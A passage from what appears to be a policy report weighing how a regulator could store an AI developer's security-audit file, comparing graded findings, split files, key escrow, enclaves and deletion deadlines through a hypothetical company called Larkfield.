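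**Encryption with the keys held elsewhere** goes further than CISA did with the chemical plants' files, which the agency could decrypt itself. If a court or another department held the key, a thief would need to break into both the agency and the key-holder. The review would slow down each time someone had to ask for the key, and if the key-holder lost it, no one could read the file. If Larkfield held the key, it could refuse to release it when the agency wanted to penalise the company. The file would still be exposed while reviewers had it open.

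Secure enclaves might reduce that last problem. These are protected areas of a chip that run a calculation without showing the data to the machine's operator. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that uses enclaves to run evaluations while keeping each side's material private, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. An agency could use an enclave to check whether any flaw in a file had stayed open for more than sixty days, but not whether the developer had been honest in the file.

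**Deletion by a fixed date** limits the number of years over which the risk adds up. The EU's AI Act already requires deletion, but Congress or the federal records authorities would have to approve the date in the United States. Deletion also has to cover any backups stored elsewhere.

Not keeping the file makes enforcement harder. If investigators suspected in 2028 that Larkfield had lied about its repairs in 2027, they would want the January file. A judge might also want it if Larkfield sued over a penalty, and an agency that expects a lawsuit normally has to keep the relevant evidence. A workable rule might let the agency delete a flaw's details once it had confirmed the repair, unless a case was pending. Larkfield would keep the original for five years, as California and New York already require for redacted passages.

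### The Larkfield file under three designs

Suppose officials review Larkfield in January and an intruder gets into the agency's network in February, while the flaw in the backup service is still unfixed.

| Design | What the agency stores | What the intruder gets | What a court could see in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on site, then a graded finding | Grades, a fingerprint of the file, and a note that one serious flaw is open | Proof that a way in exists, but not where | The grades, and the file if Larkfield still has it |
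| File split between two bodies | Entries 1 to 4, with entries 5 and 6 at another body | The sites, the team to bribe and the alarm threshold, but no way in | The whole file, if both bodies kept their parts |
| Encrypted file, with the key at another body | All six entries, unreadable without the key | Nothing readable, unless a reviewer has the file open | The whole file, if the key survives |

The split protects less than the table suggests. If the intruder had broken into the other body instead, entries 5 and 6 would have shown them how to get in. At the assumed 3 percent annual risk for each body, the chance that at least one loses its part within a year is about 6 percent, twice the risk for a single holder.

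A cleverer split would store the findings under code names and keep the key to those names elsewhere. A thief who stole only the findings would read that testers had reached a weight server "through system 7". If the thief knew how such networks usually work, that might be enough to identify the system, much as reporters recognised two of GAO's unnamed laboratories from details about a window and a loading dock.

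Encryption protects the file best while nobody is reading it. A thief would need both the file and the key, and if breaches at the two bodies were independent, the chance of losing both within a year would be about 1 in 1,100. That figure is far too low if the intruder is patient. Intruders stayed in the Pentagon's personnel unit for nine months, and someone who waited that long at Larkfield's reviewing agency would probably find a reviewer with the file open.

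The graded finding reveals the least, although a thief who read its note about an open flaw would learn that Larkfield is worth attacking soon. The agency could leave out the repair date and send an official back in April to check the work. If Larkfield later denied that the flaw had existed, the agency would have its grades, the official's notes and a fingerprint, which would help only if Larkfield had kept the file.
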